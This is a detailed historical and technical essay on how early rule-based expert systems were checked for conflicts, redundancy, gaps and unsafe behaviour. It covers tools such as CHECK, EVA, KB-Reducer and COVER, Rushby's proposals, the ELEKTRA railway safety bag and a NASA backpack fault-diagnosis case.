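| Yes | No | Yes | Rule 82: 250 or the previous dose, whichever is lower | |
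| No | No | Yes | Rule 600: the same as rule 82. Rule 69: the same, but reduced for the blood counts | Conflict |
| Yes | No | No | Default rule 76: previous dose plus 50 | |
| No | No | No | None | Missing |

The conflict could harm a patient, because the blood counts call for a lower dose and rule 600 does not take them into account. ONCOCIN stopped trying rules for a parameter once one had supplied a value, so the dose would depend on which of the two rules it tried first. A test case could expose the problem only if its patient had this exact combination.

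Rule 76 also applies in the rows for rules 80 and 82, where it gives a different dose. The checker did not report a conflict because ONCOCIN used a default rule only after all the normal ones had failed. So even this early tool took some account of how the engine used the rules. When a combination was missing, the checker wrote out the conditions of the absent rule in English and left the dose blank for the expert to fill in.

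During ONCOCIN's development, the checker found gaps that the cancer specialist had overlooked. Most of the conflicts and redundancies it found came from rules that had the wrong context and so were in the wrong table. The checker also raised a useful false alarm when it proposed a rule for a meaningless combination of values. While discussing it, the team realised that several yes-or-no parameters were really different values of a single parameter.

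A table of every combination will always include some that cannot occur. In *Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based System*, Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe give as examples pregnant males, who are impossible by definition, and alcoholic infants, who do not occur in practice. They wanted experts to specify such cases in the checker once, so that it could leave them out afterwards.

Table size is a harder problem, because a table for p parameters that can each take m values has mᵖ rows. ONCOCIN's contexts kept p small, but Preece and colleagues had two rule bases, of about 150 and 500 rules, in which more than 90% of the rules set the same parameter and so would have gone into one enormous table. The checker also examined only one table at a time, so it would have missed the rule about professors, which is redundant only because of a chain through another conclusion.

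### CHECK and the comparison of pairs

Lockheed's CHECK compared every rule with every other rule, which takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons for n rules, or 124,750 for a base of 500. It recorded the results in three tables. The first showed whether the conditions of two rules were the same, different or in conflict, or whether one set contained the other. The second did the same for their conclusions. The third recorded where one rule's conclusion was a condition of another rule. Preece and colleagues work through this example:

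```
1. university_member ∧ enrolled  → student
2. student ∧ ¬has_bsc            → undergraduate
3. student                       → undergraduate
4. student ∧ has_bsc             → graduate_student
5. university_member ∧ ¬enrolled → staff
6. student                       → enrolled
```

Rule 2 is redundant because it has the same conclusion as rule 3 and all of rule 3's conditions plus another. The third table shows a loop in which rule 1 leads to rule 6 and rule 6 leads back to rule 1. Rules 3 and 4 conflict because they classify a student with a first degree as both an undergraduate and a graduate student. CHECK's tables held enough information to show this conflict, but according to Preece and colleagues, CHECK defined two rules as conflicting only if their conditions were identical.

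Nguyen, Perkins and colleagues (1985), in *Checking an Expert Systems Knowledge Base for Consistency and Completeness*, listed missing rules among the problems that CHECK could find. But the program found missing values, such as the medium size above, and could not detect a missing combination of values if each value appeared somewhere. In *Checking a Knowledge-Based System for Consistency and Completeness*, Nguyen, Perkins and colleagues (1987) wrote more modestly that missing values can suggest missing rules. The team reported using CHECK on a wide variety of rule bases, though Preece and colleagues found no examples from real rule bases in the team's papers.

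### EVA and declared incompatibilities

Lockheed's next tool, EVA, was meant to check rule bases written in any expert-system language. In *Building Validation Tools For Knowledge-Based Systems*, Stachowitz, Chang and colleagues planned to translate every rule base into the same logical form and check it with Prolog, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover.

To test whether a rule is redundant, EVA removes it, assumes its conditions are true, and tries to prove its conclusion from the remaining rules. For the third rule about professors, EVA would assume that Marvin is a professor, then prove that he has a doctorate and is therefore a graduate. Since the proof succeeds without the third rule, that rule is redundant.

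The test for conflict depends on what the builders declare. Without any declarations, EVA can discover that the rules make a patient both male and not male, but it has no way of knowing that "male" and "pregnant" are a problem. The builders have to declare the two incompatible. EVA then tries to prove that the same person is both, working backward from that goal. Suppose the rule base contains these two rules:

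```
enlarged_prostate(x)       → male(x)
positive_pregnancy_test(x) → pregnant(x)
```

Whenever the proof reaches a fact that only the user can supply, EVA assumes the user has supplied it. Here the proof ends with two such facts, an enlarged prostate and a positive pregnancy test. The system would reach an impossible conclusion for any patient with both findings, and the builders have to decide whether such a patient could exist.

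Stachowitz and colleagues give a less obvious example. One rule classifies anything new and big as expensive, and another classifies anything broken and big as not expensive. They conflict only over something that is new, big and broken. EVA prompts the developer to say whether that combination is possible. If the developer answers no, EVA stores the answer as another incompatibility and stops warning about the conflict. This keeps the reports short, but a careless "no" can cause every later check to miss a real conflict.

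If the builders had declared that "sub" and "submarine" meant the same thing, EVA could also find conflicts between rules in which different people had used different words.

Much of this was still a plan when Stachowitz and colleagues described it. Preece and colleagues complained that the EVA papers did not clearly separate finished work from future work and contained only toy examples, so nobody could tell whether the theorem proving would work on a large rule base. Preece reported in a later survey that Lockheed had stopped developing EVA and that nobody was using it, partly because the Prolog version was hard to move to other computers.

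### KB-Reducer, worked by hand

EVA tests one declared incompatibility at a time. KB-Reducer, which Allen Ginsberg developed at AT&T Bell Laboratories in 1987, works forward from the inputs and looks for all conflicts in a single pass. *Knowledge-Base Reduction* (Ginsberg, 1988) states that the method can in principle detect every potential contradiction and redundancy in a rule base no more expressive than propositional logic, which has no variables.

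KB-Reducer computes a label for each conclusion, which lists every minimal environment, or set of input facts, that leads to it. An environment is minimal if the conclusion no longer follows once any one fact is removed. KB-Reducer can then check whether two conclusions can occur together by comparing their labels, however long the chains of rules behind them are.

Consider five invented rules for a system that advises pilots about an engine:

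```
1. climbing                  → full_power_needed
2. vibration_high ∧ climbing → bearing_at_risk
3. oil_pressure_low          → bearing_at_risk
4. bearing_at_risk           → shut_down_engine
5. full_power_needed         → hold_full_thrust
```

The builders have declared that shutting down the engine and holding full thrust are incompatible. Comparing the rules in pairs finds no errors. Only rules 4 and 5 recommend incompatible actions, and their conditions have nothing in common, so comparing them doesn't show whether both could apply at once. The ONCOCIN checker would have put them in separate tables because they set different parameters.

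KB-Reducer first sorts the rules into levels. Rules 1, 2 and 3 are at level 0 because their conditions are all inputs. Rules 4 and 5 are at level 1 because they depend on conclusions from level 0. It then processes the rules level by level:

| Rules used | Conclusion | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | full_power_needed | {climbing} |
| 2, 3 | bearing_at_risk | {vibration_high, climbing}, {oil_pressure_low} |
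| 4 | shut_down_engine | {vibration_high, climbing}, {oil_pressure_low} |
| 5 | hold_full_thrust | {climbing} |

Rule 4 has only one condition, so its conclusion gets the same label as that condition. For a rule with two conditions, KB-Reducer combines each environment of the first with each environment of the second, then discards combinations that are impermissible or not minimal.

Next, KB-Reducer compares the labels of the two incompatible actions. The environment {climbing} is contained in {vibration_high, climbing}, so whenever vibration is high during a climb, the system will tell the pilot both to shut down the engine and to hold full thrust. KB-Reducer reports this as a contradiction.

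KB-Reducer also compares {climbing} with {oil_pressure_low}. Neither contains the other, but the declarations don't rule out low oil pressure during a climb, so it reports a potential contradiction. The builders could remove this second report by declaring the combination impossible, but that would be unwise because an engine can lose oil pressure during a climb. KB-Reducer records which rules produced each environment, so the builders can trace the problem to rules 1, 3, 4 and 5, but they still have to decide what the pilot should do.

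Boeing later extended the tool to rules that contain equations. In *Knowledge Base Reduction for Verifying Rule Bases Containing Equations*, Williamson and Dahl (1993) kept the two tests separate because conflicts of the first kind, in which one environment contains the other, tended to be the most serious.

These results hold only if the inference engine has all the inputs before it starts reasoning, fires every rule whose conditions are true, and never withdraws a conclusion. KB-Reducer also cannot process a circular rule base, since rules that depend on each other have no level. It finds the loop while sorting the rules, but the builders must remove it before the other checks can run.

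### An error in the error checker

KB-Reducer's original test for redundancy was itself incorrect. Preece found that its results depended on the order in which the tool had computed the labels, though this order does not affect which rules are redundant. For example, a tool that judges each rule as soon as it has processed it would find A ∧ B → M redundant if it had already processed A → M, but would miss the redundancy if it processed the longer rule first.

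Preece and colleagues credit the corrected method to a 1989 report by Ginsberg and Williamson, *Checking Quasi-First-Order-Logic Rule-Based Systems for Inconsistency and Redundancy*. Once all the labels are complete, the tool reports a rule as redundant unless it is the only source of some environment in some label.

Even the corrected report can list rules that are not safe to delete together. Take the rules p → q, q → r and p → r, where p is the only input. The label of r is {p}, and it would stay the same without the second rule or without the third, so KB-Reducer reports both. The builder can delete either one, but deleting both would leave no way to reach r. EVA's test would report only the third rule. When it assumes that q is true and removes the second rule, it can no longer prove r. EVA tests whether a rule follows logically from the others, while KB-Reducer tests whether the rule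 makes any difference to a user who can supply only p.

### What a complete check costs

Each input can appear in an environment as true, appear as false or be absent, so KB-Reducer may generate up to 3ⁿ environments for n inputs. With 25 inputs, that is about 850 billion. Ginsberg argued that real rule bases would rarely come near this limit, because someone would have to write rules that distinguished between nearly all of those combinations.

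The early measurements supported him. Ginsberg's companion paper on revising rule bases, *Theory Revision via Prior Operationalization* (1988), reports that KB-Reducer processed a base of about 50 rules in 40 seconds and one of about 150 rules in 5 minutes. A larger rule base, for rheumatology, had 84 possible inputs, which would allow about 10⁴⁰ environments, but KB-Reducer generated only 34,522, in about 10 hours of processor time. Preece and colleagues probably describe the same rule base, since they also give 10 hours and about 35,000 environments. They report 570 rules and Ginsberg reports 367, but he counted them after translation into KB-Reducer's format.

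Williamson and Dahl had more difficulty at Boeing, where their version analysed a base of 123 rules in just over 5 minutes but took about 120 hours on one of 156 rules. Running time evidently depended more on how the rules were connected than on how many there were. On most of the rule bases they tried, the program never finished computing the labels. They therefore interrupted the computation and checked only the rules processed so far, typically about two-thirds of the base. Any conflict found this way was also a conflict in the full rule base, but the unprocessed third could contain more.

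Preece reports that none of the Boeing rule bases verified so far had shown worst-case growth. This is only weakly reassuring, because growth far below the worst case stopped most of Williamson and Dahl's runs.

Checking a rule base takes much less computation when the rules are restricted in what they can express. *Logical Testing for Rule-Base Management* (Glover and Greenberg, 1988) describes a method for rule bases made up of simple implications such as A → B. It finds inconsistency and circularity in time proportional to the size of the rule base. For rules in full first-order logic, no program can find every conflict and always finish. When rules contained arithmetic, Williamson and Dahl had to rely on quick approximate tests, and their tool occasionally reported false problems and missed real ones.

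### COVER and cheaper checks first

COVER, which Preece's group at Concordia University in Montreal developed with Bell Canada, grouped its checks by how long they took to run. The integrity check looked for misspelt or unused conclusions, conditions that nothing could satisfy, and missing values. Its running time grew in proportion to the number of rules, and a builder could run it after every few additions. The rule check compared rules in pairs, so its running time grew with the square of their number. The chain check followed inferences back to the inputs, as KB-Reducer did. It often took several hours and was worth running only after major changes.

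Running the fast, simple checks first also made the reports easier to read. Suppose two rules lead to N, and N leads to M by one rule and to ¬M by another. The last two rules contradict each other. A comparison of pairs reports this once, but a chain check reports it again for every route to N, so in a large rule base one bad pair can produce pages of reports. The simple checks were also useful in themselves, since in Preece's experience the integrity check found the highest percentage of faults.

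COVER's main advance was a practical search for missing rules that took chains of rules into account. It tried only combinations of inputs that existing rules connected. It started with the smallest combinations, and once it found a gap, it skipped larger combinations containing the same gap. For a base of 144 rules with 49 parameters of three values each, COVER generated about 11,000 environments (combinations of inputs). A table like ONCOCIN's would have needed 3⁴⁹ combinations, or about 2.4 × 10²³.

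Both economies have a price. If the builders never wrote a rule that connected two inputs, COVER may overlook the very combination they forgot. It can also describe a gap too broadly, as in an example from Preece and colleagues:

```
enrolled ∧ ¬has_bsc → undergraduate
¬enrolled ∧ has_bsc → staff
has_bsc ∧ teaches   → professor
```

COVER reports two gaps: people who are not enrolled and have no first degree, and people who do not teach. The first is correct, but the second is too broad, because the rules classify an enrolled person who has no degree and does not teach as an undergraduate. The actual gap is enrolled people who have a degree and do not teach. COVER stopped at "does not teach" because no rule contains that condition, so it never checked the longer combination. Preece and colleagues defend short reports because a table would overwhelm the builder with overly specific cases,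 but the builder still has to work out where the gap is.

### Rules as statements and rules as instructions

Even a complete check would cover only the rules, not the world they describe. The mechanic's rule that a car with working lights can't have a flat battery would pass all four tests but would mislead the owner of a car with two batteries. The only information about the world that these checks use is people's declarations that certain things cannot happen together. Preece and colleagues also left out rule bases with certainty factors, such as MYCIN and Mr. Holmes's alarm, because the meaning of such rules was too poorly defined for the logic they used.

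The tools also treat each rule as a statement that is true or false, which is its declarative meaning. But in many expert systems a rule was an instruction. The engine kept a list of current facts, called the working memory, and each rule that fired added or removed facts. What a rule does to this list is its procedural meaning, which can depend on the order in which rules fire. Zhang and Luqi (1999), in *Approximate declarative semantics for rule base anomalies*, warn that a purely logical reading of such rules is only approximate, and that the same starting facts may lead to different results.

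The approximation can produce a false alarm. "If the valve is open and the pressure is low, close the valve" is a sensible instruction. Read as a logical statement, it becomes

```
valve_open ∧ pressure_low → ¬valve_open
```

which contradicts one of its own conditions. Zhang and Luqi's classification counts this pattern as an inconsistency.

It can also hide a fault:

```
vibration_high → alarm
¬alarm         → report_normal
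```

In logic, high vibration means that there is an alarm, so the second rule does not apply and the rules do not conflict. But many engines treat ¬alarm as true whenever "alarm" is absent from the working memory. If such an engine tries the second rule first, it finds no alarm and reports that everything is normal, then fires the first rule and raises the alarm. KB-Reducer would find no conflict here, because its labels are correct only if the engine works out whether there is an alarm before it applies the second rule.

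By the early 1990s several groups were treating rules as instructions and verifying them with methods from conventional programming. They tried to prove that no sequence of rule firings from a valid starting point could reach a forbidden state, such as a working memory that described a pregnant male. Preece found that most had succeeded only on toy problems, including tic-tac-toe and a program for bagging groceries, and that even these took much effort. The exception was IBM, which had adapted its Cleanroom development method to an industrial system.

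These proofs also needed a formal statement of what the system must or must not do, and Preece reports that the people attempting them had serious difficulty obtaining one. KB-Reducer could look for contradictions without such a statement, because a contradiction is suspicious in any rule base.

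## What can a system be checked against when nobody can specify its task?

Formal statements were scarce, and many expert-system projects had no adequate requirements of any kind. In a 1987 paper that Rushby quotes at length, Green and Keyes explained why. Some buyers did not fully understand their own needs, and others left requirements out of the contract because they thought them too constraining or not worth the cost. When a team developed a system by showing prototypes to the customer, the requirements changed quickly and sometimes nobody recorded the changes. Testers then had to guess what to test, and they had no accepted way to judge the results. The experts available to judge them might be prejudiced or too close to the project, and some problems were too hard for any human to solve reliably.

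Green and Keyes described a vicious circle. Customers did not require verification and validation of expert systems because nobody knew how to do it. Nobody knew how because nobody had done it, and nobody did it because no customer required it.

Without a specification, failures could also go unnoticed after delivery. Rushby points out that almost any output may look reasonable at the time, and the error may emerge only when a pathologist performs an autopsy or a mechanic strips down the engine. A lack of complaints from users is therefore weak evidence that a system works. Panels of experts could grade a system's answers, but they were slow and expensive and often disagreed, so Rushby looked for other things to check a system against.

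### Small changes to the input

A tester who doesn't know the right answer can still check whether similar cases get similar answers. Suppose an engine adviser recommends continuing the flight when the oil pressure is 41 and shutting down the engine when it is 40. Somebody should check whether there is a good reason for the change, such as a manufacturer's limit.

Such checks address Rushby's warning that an inference engine can give very different answers to nearly identical cases. He recommended sensitivity analysis, which means systematically varying the inputs of each test case, the certainty the user attaches to them and the certainty factors in the rules. This gets more information out of the few cases that experts have graded. MYCIN's developers had varied its certainty factors and found that the exact values made little difference. Their finding doesn't show that MYCIN's method of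 combining the factors was sound, and that method was the problem with Mr. Holmes's alarm.

Sensitivity analysis assumes that small changes in the input should cause small changes in the output. Rushby warns that this is sometimes false, since two patients with superficially similar symptoms may have very different diseases. A system that is consistently wrong will also pass this analysis.

In normal use, an inference engine may stop at the first line of reasoning that succeeds. Rushby proposed a related check, a test mode in which the engine would follow all lines of reasoning and show whether they led to different answers. No engine on the market had such a mode, but some let the user choose the strategy for selecting rules, so a tester could at least repeat each case under every strategy.

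Four months after Rushby's report, NASA published a mathematical form of sensitivity analysis from the Draper Laboratory, by Beaton, Adams and Harrison (1989), in *Reliability and Performance Evaluation of Systems Containing Embedded Rule-Based Expert Systems*. Take a rule that leads from A to B. The expert system gives A a probability a. It assumes that B has probability p if A is true and q if A is false, so the probability of B is

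b = pa + q(1 − a)

If the true values differ from these by small errors Δa, Δp and Δq, the resulting error in b is approximately

Δb ≈ (p − q)Δa + aΔp + (1 − a)Δq

If a = 0.2, p = 0.9 and q = 0.1, an error of 0.1 in p changes b by only 0.02, but the same error in q changes it by 0.08. The designer should therefore put more effort into finding out how often B occurs without A. For a chain of rules, Beaton and colleagues combine these effects step by step to find which inputs and rules most influence the final decision.

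The calculation applies to only one sequence of rules, and a different scenario needs a new calculation. It can't detect the jump that worried Rushby, which happens when a slightly different input makes a different rule fire. The tester still has to vary the inputs and run the system to find those jumps.

### A simple formula as a rival

Rushby also suggested comparing an expert system with a simple formula. Since the 1950s, psychologists had found that a weighted sum of a few measurements could often match or beat an expert's judgement. In one experiment, judges predicted the grades of students at the University of Oregon. The judges averaged 0.37, where 1 would be perfect. Formulas fitted to the judges' predictions scored 0.43, and a formula that gave every measurement equal weight scored 0.60.

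Rushby knew of only one direct comparison between such formulas and an expert system, in predicting the severity of hailstorms from radar images. On 453 cases the expert system scored 0.38, while a formula fitted to the outcomes of 75 earlier cases scored 0.36 and cost far less to build. An expert system that cannot clearly beat such a formula is hardly worth having, so the formula sets the minimum standard it should meet.

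The formula can also reduce the work of grading. The tester runs the formula and the expert system on many cases, accepts most of the answers on which they agree, and sends the disagreements to a human expert. This is a good way to find interesting cases, but it is risky where safety is at stake. The formula is a weighted sum, so it takes no account of exceptional circumstances. If the expert system also overlooks an exception, the two will agree on the wrong answer and the human expert may never see the case.

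### How badly may it perform?

Rushby's main proposal was to divide the requirements for an expert system into three groups, so that the vague ones would not prevent engineers from stating the others precisely.

- **Service requirements** cover everything that does not call for expertise, such as input and output formats, speed and the explanations the system must give. Engineers can state and test these as they would for any other program.
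- **Desired competency** is how well the system should perform. It may have to remain as vague as "diagnose this machine's faults as well as the factory's experts do".
- **Minimum competency** is how badly the system is allowed to perform. Rushby hoped that engineers could often state this exactly, even when they could not define good performance.

His main example is AALPS, a program developed at his own institute, SRI, to plan how the army should load tanks, helicopters and other equipment onto transport aircraft. The best plan is hard to define, and recognising it is even harder. But if the crew will drop the equipment by parachute, the aircraft must stay balanced while they move each item to the ramp and release it. A second program can check this by calculating the centre of gravity at every stage.

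Some invented figures show how the check works. An aircraft weighs 60 tonnes without its cargo, and its centre of gravity is 20 metres behind the nose. With cargo aboard, the centre of gravity must stay between 19 and 21 metres. The aircraft carries a 10-tonne vehicle and a 6-tonne vehicle, one at 14 metres and the other at 26 metres, and both leave by a ramp at 30 metres. To find the centre of gravity, the checker multiplies each weight by its position, adds the results and divides by the total weight. If the heavy vehicle is in front, the centre of gravity at take-off is

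(60 × 20 + 10 × 14 + 6 × 26) / 76 ≈ 19.7 metres

The vehicle at the back leaves first. The checker repeats the calculation for each stage of both possible plans:

| Stage | Heavy vehicle in front | Light vehicle in front |
|---|---|---|
| Take-off | 19.7 m | 20.3 m |
| First vehicle at the ramp | 20.0 m | 20.8 m |
| First vehicle gone | 19.1 m | 19.5 m |
| Second vehicle at the ramp | **21.4 m** | 20.9 m |
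| Both vehicles gone | 20.0 m | 20.0 m |

Both plans are safe at take-off and after each drop, but in the plan with the heavy vehicle in front, the aircraft becomes tail-heavy when that vehicle reaches the ramp. The checker rejects that plan without using any information about how AALPS produced it.

The checker still depends on correct weights, and it cannot judge whether a plan is good. A plan that left all the equipment on the ground would pass. AALPS would therefore also need a test of its desired competency, perhaps a comparison with experienced loading officers. Rushby thought that serious users might care more about a formal guarantee limiting how badly the system could perform than about evidence that it performs well.

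In some fields even the minimum is hard to state. A program that classifies aircraft as friendly or hostile can't be checked against a separate definition of a hostile aircraft, because there isn't one. Rushby suggests a partial rule that the program must classify an aircraft as hostile if it has locked its fire-control radar onto you, whatever the other evidence. A similar rule for a medical program might forbid prescribing any drug to which the patient is allergic, but a program that satisfied this rule could still prescribe the wrong antibiotic to every patient.

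### Proving the minimum

A checker has to examine every plan, whereas a mathematical proof that AALPS could never produce an unbalanced plan would need to be done only once. Rushby thought such proofs might be feasible for some minimum requirements, and he illustrated the method with a textbook expert system for bagging groceries.

Three rules put large, medium and small items into bags. A bag is full when it holds 6 large, 12 medium or 24 small items, and it may break if the contents weigh 30 pounds. The heaviest large item weighs 4 pounds, and the heaviest medium and small items weigh 2 pounds each. All bags start empty and therefore safe, so it is enough to show that no rule can make a safe bag unsafe.

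The rules for large and medium items can each fill a bag to at most 24 pounds (6 × 4 and 12 × 2). But the rule for small items allows 24 of them, and 15 can weigh 30 pounds. The proof fails there, which identifies the rule to change. Nobody could test every order to establish that the bags are safe, because a shop with six products has about 8 × 10⁷⁷ possible orders of up to 100 items.

This system is tiny, and the proof works because somebody has stated the weight limit and the rules have a clear meaning. Rushby complained that expert system languages usually lacked precise definitions, which made proofs about larger systems much harder.

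### Putting faults into a simulator

For expert systems that diagnose machines, Rushby proposed a test that supplies the right answers automatically. Inferring a fault from its symptoms is hard, but a good model of the machine can easily predict the symptoms of a given fault. The tester puts a fault into the model, gives the resulting readings to the expert system, and compares its diagnosis with the fault. No expert has to grade the answers, so the tester can run as many cases as computing time allows.

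The model could in principle make the diagnosis itself by trying faults until one produced the observed symptoms, but this may take too long in an emergency. If 100 parts can each fail in one way, there are 161,700 combinations of three failures.

Rushby reports a small test of this kind by Pearce, who had two expert systems for diagnosing faults in a satellite's electrical power supply. Engineers had written one by hand and generated the other automatically from a model of the supply.

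| | Written by hand | Generated from a model |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | 110 | 75 |
| Problems reported by a rule checker | 7 | 0 |
| Simulated faults diagnosed correctly | 10 of 14 | 14 of 14 |

The generated system also took half as long to develop. Rushby concluded that rule checkers treat the symptoms of unreliability, and that builders should write and examine a model instead of a collection of rules. For critical applications, he recommended abandoning expert systems whose rules were not based on a causal model.

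Pearce's result suggests this, but 14 faults are too few to support such a broad conclusion. The systems differed on only four, and if they were equally good, all four would favour the same system by chance one time in eight. The generated system may also have had an advantage if its model and the simulator shared assumptions about the satellite. A simulator can't expose a mistake that it shares with the system it is testing. For example, a simulator of a car with one battery would confirm the mechanic's rule that if the lights work, the battery isn't flat.

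*Formal verification of AI software* (Rushby and Whitehurst, 1989) proposes two ways to write formal specifications for such systems, constraint satisfaction and model inversion. Constraint satisfaction suits AALPS, where any plan that meets the stated conditions is acceptable. Model inversion suits diagnosis, where the answer should be a fault that would make the model produce the observed symptoms. If two faults produce the same symptoms, either should count as correct.

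### A checker that made the aircraft less safe

A second program can also check decisions while the system is running, but this does not always make the system safer. Beaton and colleagues analysed an example they invented, a 16-rule expert system for a fighter aircraft. The aircraft has four control surfaces for pitch and can fly with any three. A conventional fault detector decides within milliseconds whether a surface has failed and, if so, takes it out of use. In their example, an undetected failure destroys the aircraft, so the detector has to react to very slight evidence and sometimes removes a healthy surface. The expert system then has a few seconds to collect more measurements and try small manoeuvres. If it concludes that the alarm was false, it puts the surface back into use.

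The expert system made the aircraft less reliable at every setting tested, even though it was always more likely to overrule a false alarm than a real one.

A false alarm deprives the aircraft only of its spare surface, which matters only if another surface then fails. Even an expert system that corrected every false alarm would therefore prevent only 2.6 aircraft losses in a billion one-hour flights. Real failures occur about 40,000 times in a billion flights, and overruling the alarm for one of them destroys the aircraft. The expert system would do more harm than good if it overruled the alarm for more than about one real failure in 15,000.

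Beaton and colleagues admit that the expert system was a poor design, the product of one month's work and "questionable expertise". They wanted to show that an analysis could reveal this early. A simulation gave almost the same error rates as their calculations, which supports the arithmetic but not the probabilities they had assumed.

### ELEKTRA's safety bag

A checker is less likely to do this kind of harm if it can only refuse actions and refusing is safe. Railway signalling usually meets both conditions because a train can stop. Bellini, Nesi and Zaza describe an interlocking as an arrangement of signals at a junction that shows "stop" unless the route is clear and safe. In 1985 Alcatel Austria began developing an electronic interlocking, ELEKTRA, in which a rule-based program checks the commands of a conventional program.

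The conventional program calculates how to set the points and signals for each train. The rule-based program, the safety bag, has its own rules about what is dangerous. *Using Artificial Intelligence Technology in Failsafe Realtime Systems* (Nejdl, Neuhold and Theuretzbacher, 1987) describes a prototype with about 100 to 200 such rules. A simplified example might be that a signal may show "proceed" only if every section of track on the route is empty and all the points are locked in the right position. If the conventional program issues a command to show "proceed" while a train is still on the route, the safety bag blocks the command and the signal stays at "stop".

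Here the AI technique checks a conventional program, whereas in most of the systems so far the AI technique was the part that needed checking. If-then rules suit this job because an engineer can write each safety condition as a separate rule, which a signalling expert can read and dispute. The rules set a minimum competency requirement for the conventional program, much as the balance limits did for AALPS, so they don't have to specify the best way to run the trains.

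*The ELEKTRA railway signalling system* (Kantz and Koza, 1995) describes how ELEKTRA guards against two kinds of failure. Triplicated hardware keeps the system running if a computer breaks down. Because three copies of the same program would all make the same mistake, ELEKTRA also has two channels with different designs.

A safety standard later listed the safety bag as a general technique. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2009), the Indian edition of an international standard from 2000, defines it as a monitor on an independent computer, built to a different specification. Its only job is to ensure that the main computer performs "safe, not necessarily correct, actions". The different specification is important because two programs written from the same specification can both contain its mistakes,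 even when different teams write them.

A safety bag also has to react quickly. Alcatel's engineers developed a rule language, PAMELA, for time-critical work. *The Challenge of Real-time Process Control* (Barachini and Theuretzbacher, 1988) mentions that the company was using it for an expert system with hundreds of rules to monitor railway stations, probably ELEKTRA's safety bag. In PAMELA, an urgent rule can interrupt a running rule and change or delete a fact that the interrupted rule is using. PAMELA has functions that detect this, but the programmer has to remember to call them. So the safety bag's own rules need careful checking too, including how they interrupt one another.

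If the safety bag works properly and receives correct information, it can stop any command that breaks one of its rules, but not a dangerous command that no rule covers. If a faulty sensor reports an occupied track as empty, both programs may treat it as empty. The safety bag also can't ensure that a train reaches the right platform or arrives on time. If a rule is too strict, it will hold up trains unnecessarily, and staff may then have to move them under manual procedures without the interlocking's full protection.

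The first ELEKTRA system went into operation in 1989, and Kantz and Koza counted about 15 by 1995. Thales' *LockTrac 6111 ESTW L90* shows that the product stayed on sale as LockTrac 6131 ELEKTRA, rated at the highest safety level and with two different software channels. The design was evidently practical, but the early operating record was too short to establish how safe it was. Fifteen systems could have run for at most about 90 years in total by 1995. Even if none had failed dangerously, that record would show with 95% confidence only that the rate was below one dangerous failure per system every 30 years. The case for ELEKTRA's safety therefore had to rest mainly on the quality of its rules and the independence of its two channels.

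## How many faults did the checking methods find?

The case for ELEKTRA rested mainly on the quality of its rules, and therefore on how well engineers could find the bad ones. Between 1990 and 1997, five groups of researchers studied how well the checking methods worked. Two examined rule bases that others had built and reported the faults they found. The other three seeded faults, meaning they inserted them on purpose so that they knew how many there were to find.

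### The rules for an astronaut's backpack

Rushby and Crow (1990) give the most detailed account in *Evaluation of an Expert System for Fault Detection, Isolation, and Recovery*, which examines a prototype expert system for NASA's Manned Maneuvering Unit, a backpack with 24 gas thrusters that let an astronaut fly outside the shuttle. The backpack had two sides, A and B, each with its own control electronics and 12 of the thrusters. Normally the two sides shared the work. If one failed, the pilot could switch to a backup mode that used only the other side. If that failed too, the shuttle had to rescue the pilot.

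Pilots had to diagnose such failures themselves. McDonnell Douglas wrote the prototype in CLIPS, NASA's rule language, to see whether a program could do it for them. Of its 104 rules, 73 specified which thrusters should fire for each command. For example, a command to pitch in the positive direction should turn on thrusters B1 and F3 on side A and leave the rest off. If the actual settings differed, a rule recorded a failure and marked the side as suspect. Another 14 rules chose which side to use in backup mode, 7 checked the fuel tanks and thrusters, and 10 printed messages and ran the demonstration.

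Rushby and Crow listed 11 problems, and three of them could have hidden a real failure from the pilot. The first arose when a thruster fired without a command from the pilot. This is clearly a fault, but the program went into an infinite loop and never reported it.

The second fault appeared when the pilot gave two commands at once. The backpack could turn and move forward at the same time, but the rules assumed a single command. With two, none of the testing rules applied, and the program reported normal operation without having tested anything.

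The third problem was harder to find. When the program marked side A as suspect, it switched side B off so that it could test A alone in backup mode. Two groups of rules were then ready to fire. One compared the thrusters with the command and recorded a failure if they did not match. The other declared A good if no failure was on record. The program worked only if the comparison came first, which it did because that version of CLIPS gave priority to rules that appeared earlier in the file. The CLIPS documentation explicitly did not guarantee this order. Rushby and Crow tried putting the recovery rules ahead of the testing rules, with side A broken in both modes. The program marked A as suspect, but then declared it good without testing it.

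Ordinary testing would not have exposed this fault, because the original file ran correctly on the version of CLIPS that everybody was using. Rushby and Crow found it when they tried to verify the rules against a diagram of the recovery procedure and could not explain why the program worked. They recommended giving CLIPS a test mode that fires equally ranked rules in random order.

Reading the rules or running a checking utility supplied with CLIPS revealed most of the other problems. Two rules had the same name, and one rule recorded "thruster" where others checked for "thrusters". Four rules for roll commands from the gyroscope required the automatic attitude hold to be off when it should have been on. By my count, static analysis (examining the rules without running them) found seven of the 11 problems. Running the program found the other four, including the three dangerous ones.

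Rushby and Crow also questioned the recovery procedure. After a failure on side A, the program tested A in backup mode before it tried B. They thought a side that had failed in normal operation would almost certainly be faulty in backup mode too, so this test could fire the wrong thrusters with the pilot attached, and switching straight to B would be safer. A rule checker could not have detected this risk, because the rules implemented the procedure as its designers intended.

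### Finding paths through a rule base

Rushby and Crow tested the backpack program systematically by dividing its possible inputs into 11 groups. The program should treat all the inputs in a group alike, so a few cases from each should be enough. One group had no command, one had several commands, and the other nine had a single command with different combinations of working and failed sides. To confirm that the grouping was sound, they generated thousands of cases automatically and tested seven of the groups exhaustively. The program failed in four of the 11 groups, including the one with no command and the one with several. In the other two, it reported that both sides had failed before it had finished testing them, though it went on to choose the correct side.

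Testers of ordinary software also try to run every path through the code. A rule base has no written paths, because the inference engine decides which rule comes next. Rushby and Crow therefore proposed an execution-flow graph, in which each rule is a point and an arrow leads from one rule to another if the first rule's conclusion supplies a condition of the second. They leave the arrow out if the first rule also concludes something that would block the second, or if the conditions of the two rules contradict each other.

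They tried the method on five rules adapted from an example by the computer scientist James Kiper:

```
1. A     → B
2. B     → C
3. B ∧ C → D
4. A     → D
5. C ∧ D → E
```

Rule 1 has arrows to rules 2 and 3, both of which need B. Rule 2 has arrows to rules 3 and 5, and rules 3 and 4 each have an arrow to rule 5. A tester would follow every route along the arrows, but some routes are impossible. The route from rule 4 to rule 5 makes it look as if rule 4 can trigger rule 5 by itself, even though rule 5 also needs C. Rushby and Crow fix this by joining the arrows of rules that have to act together, such as rules 2 and 4.

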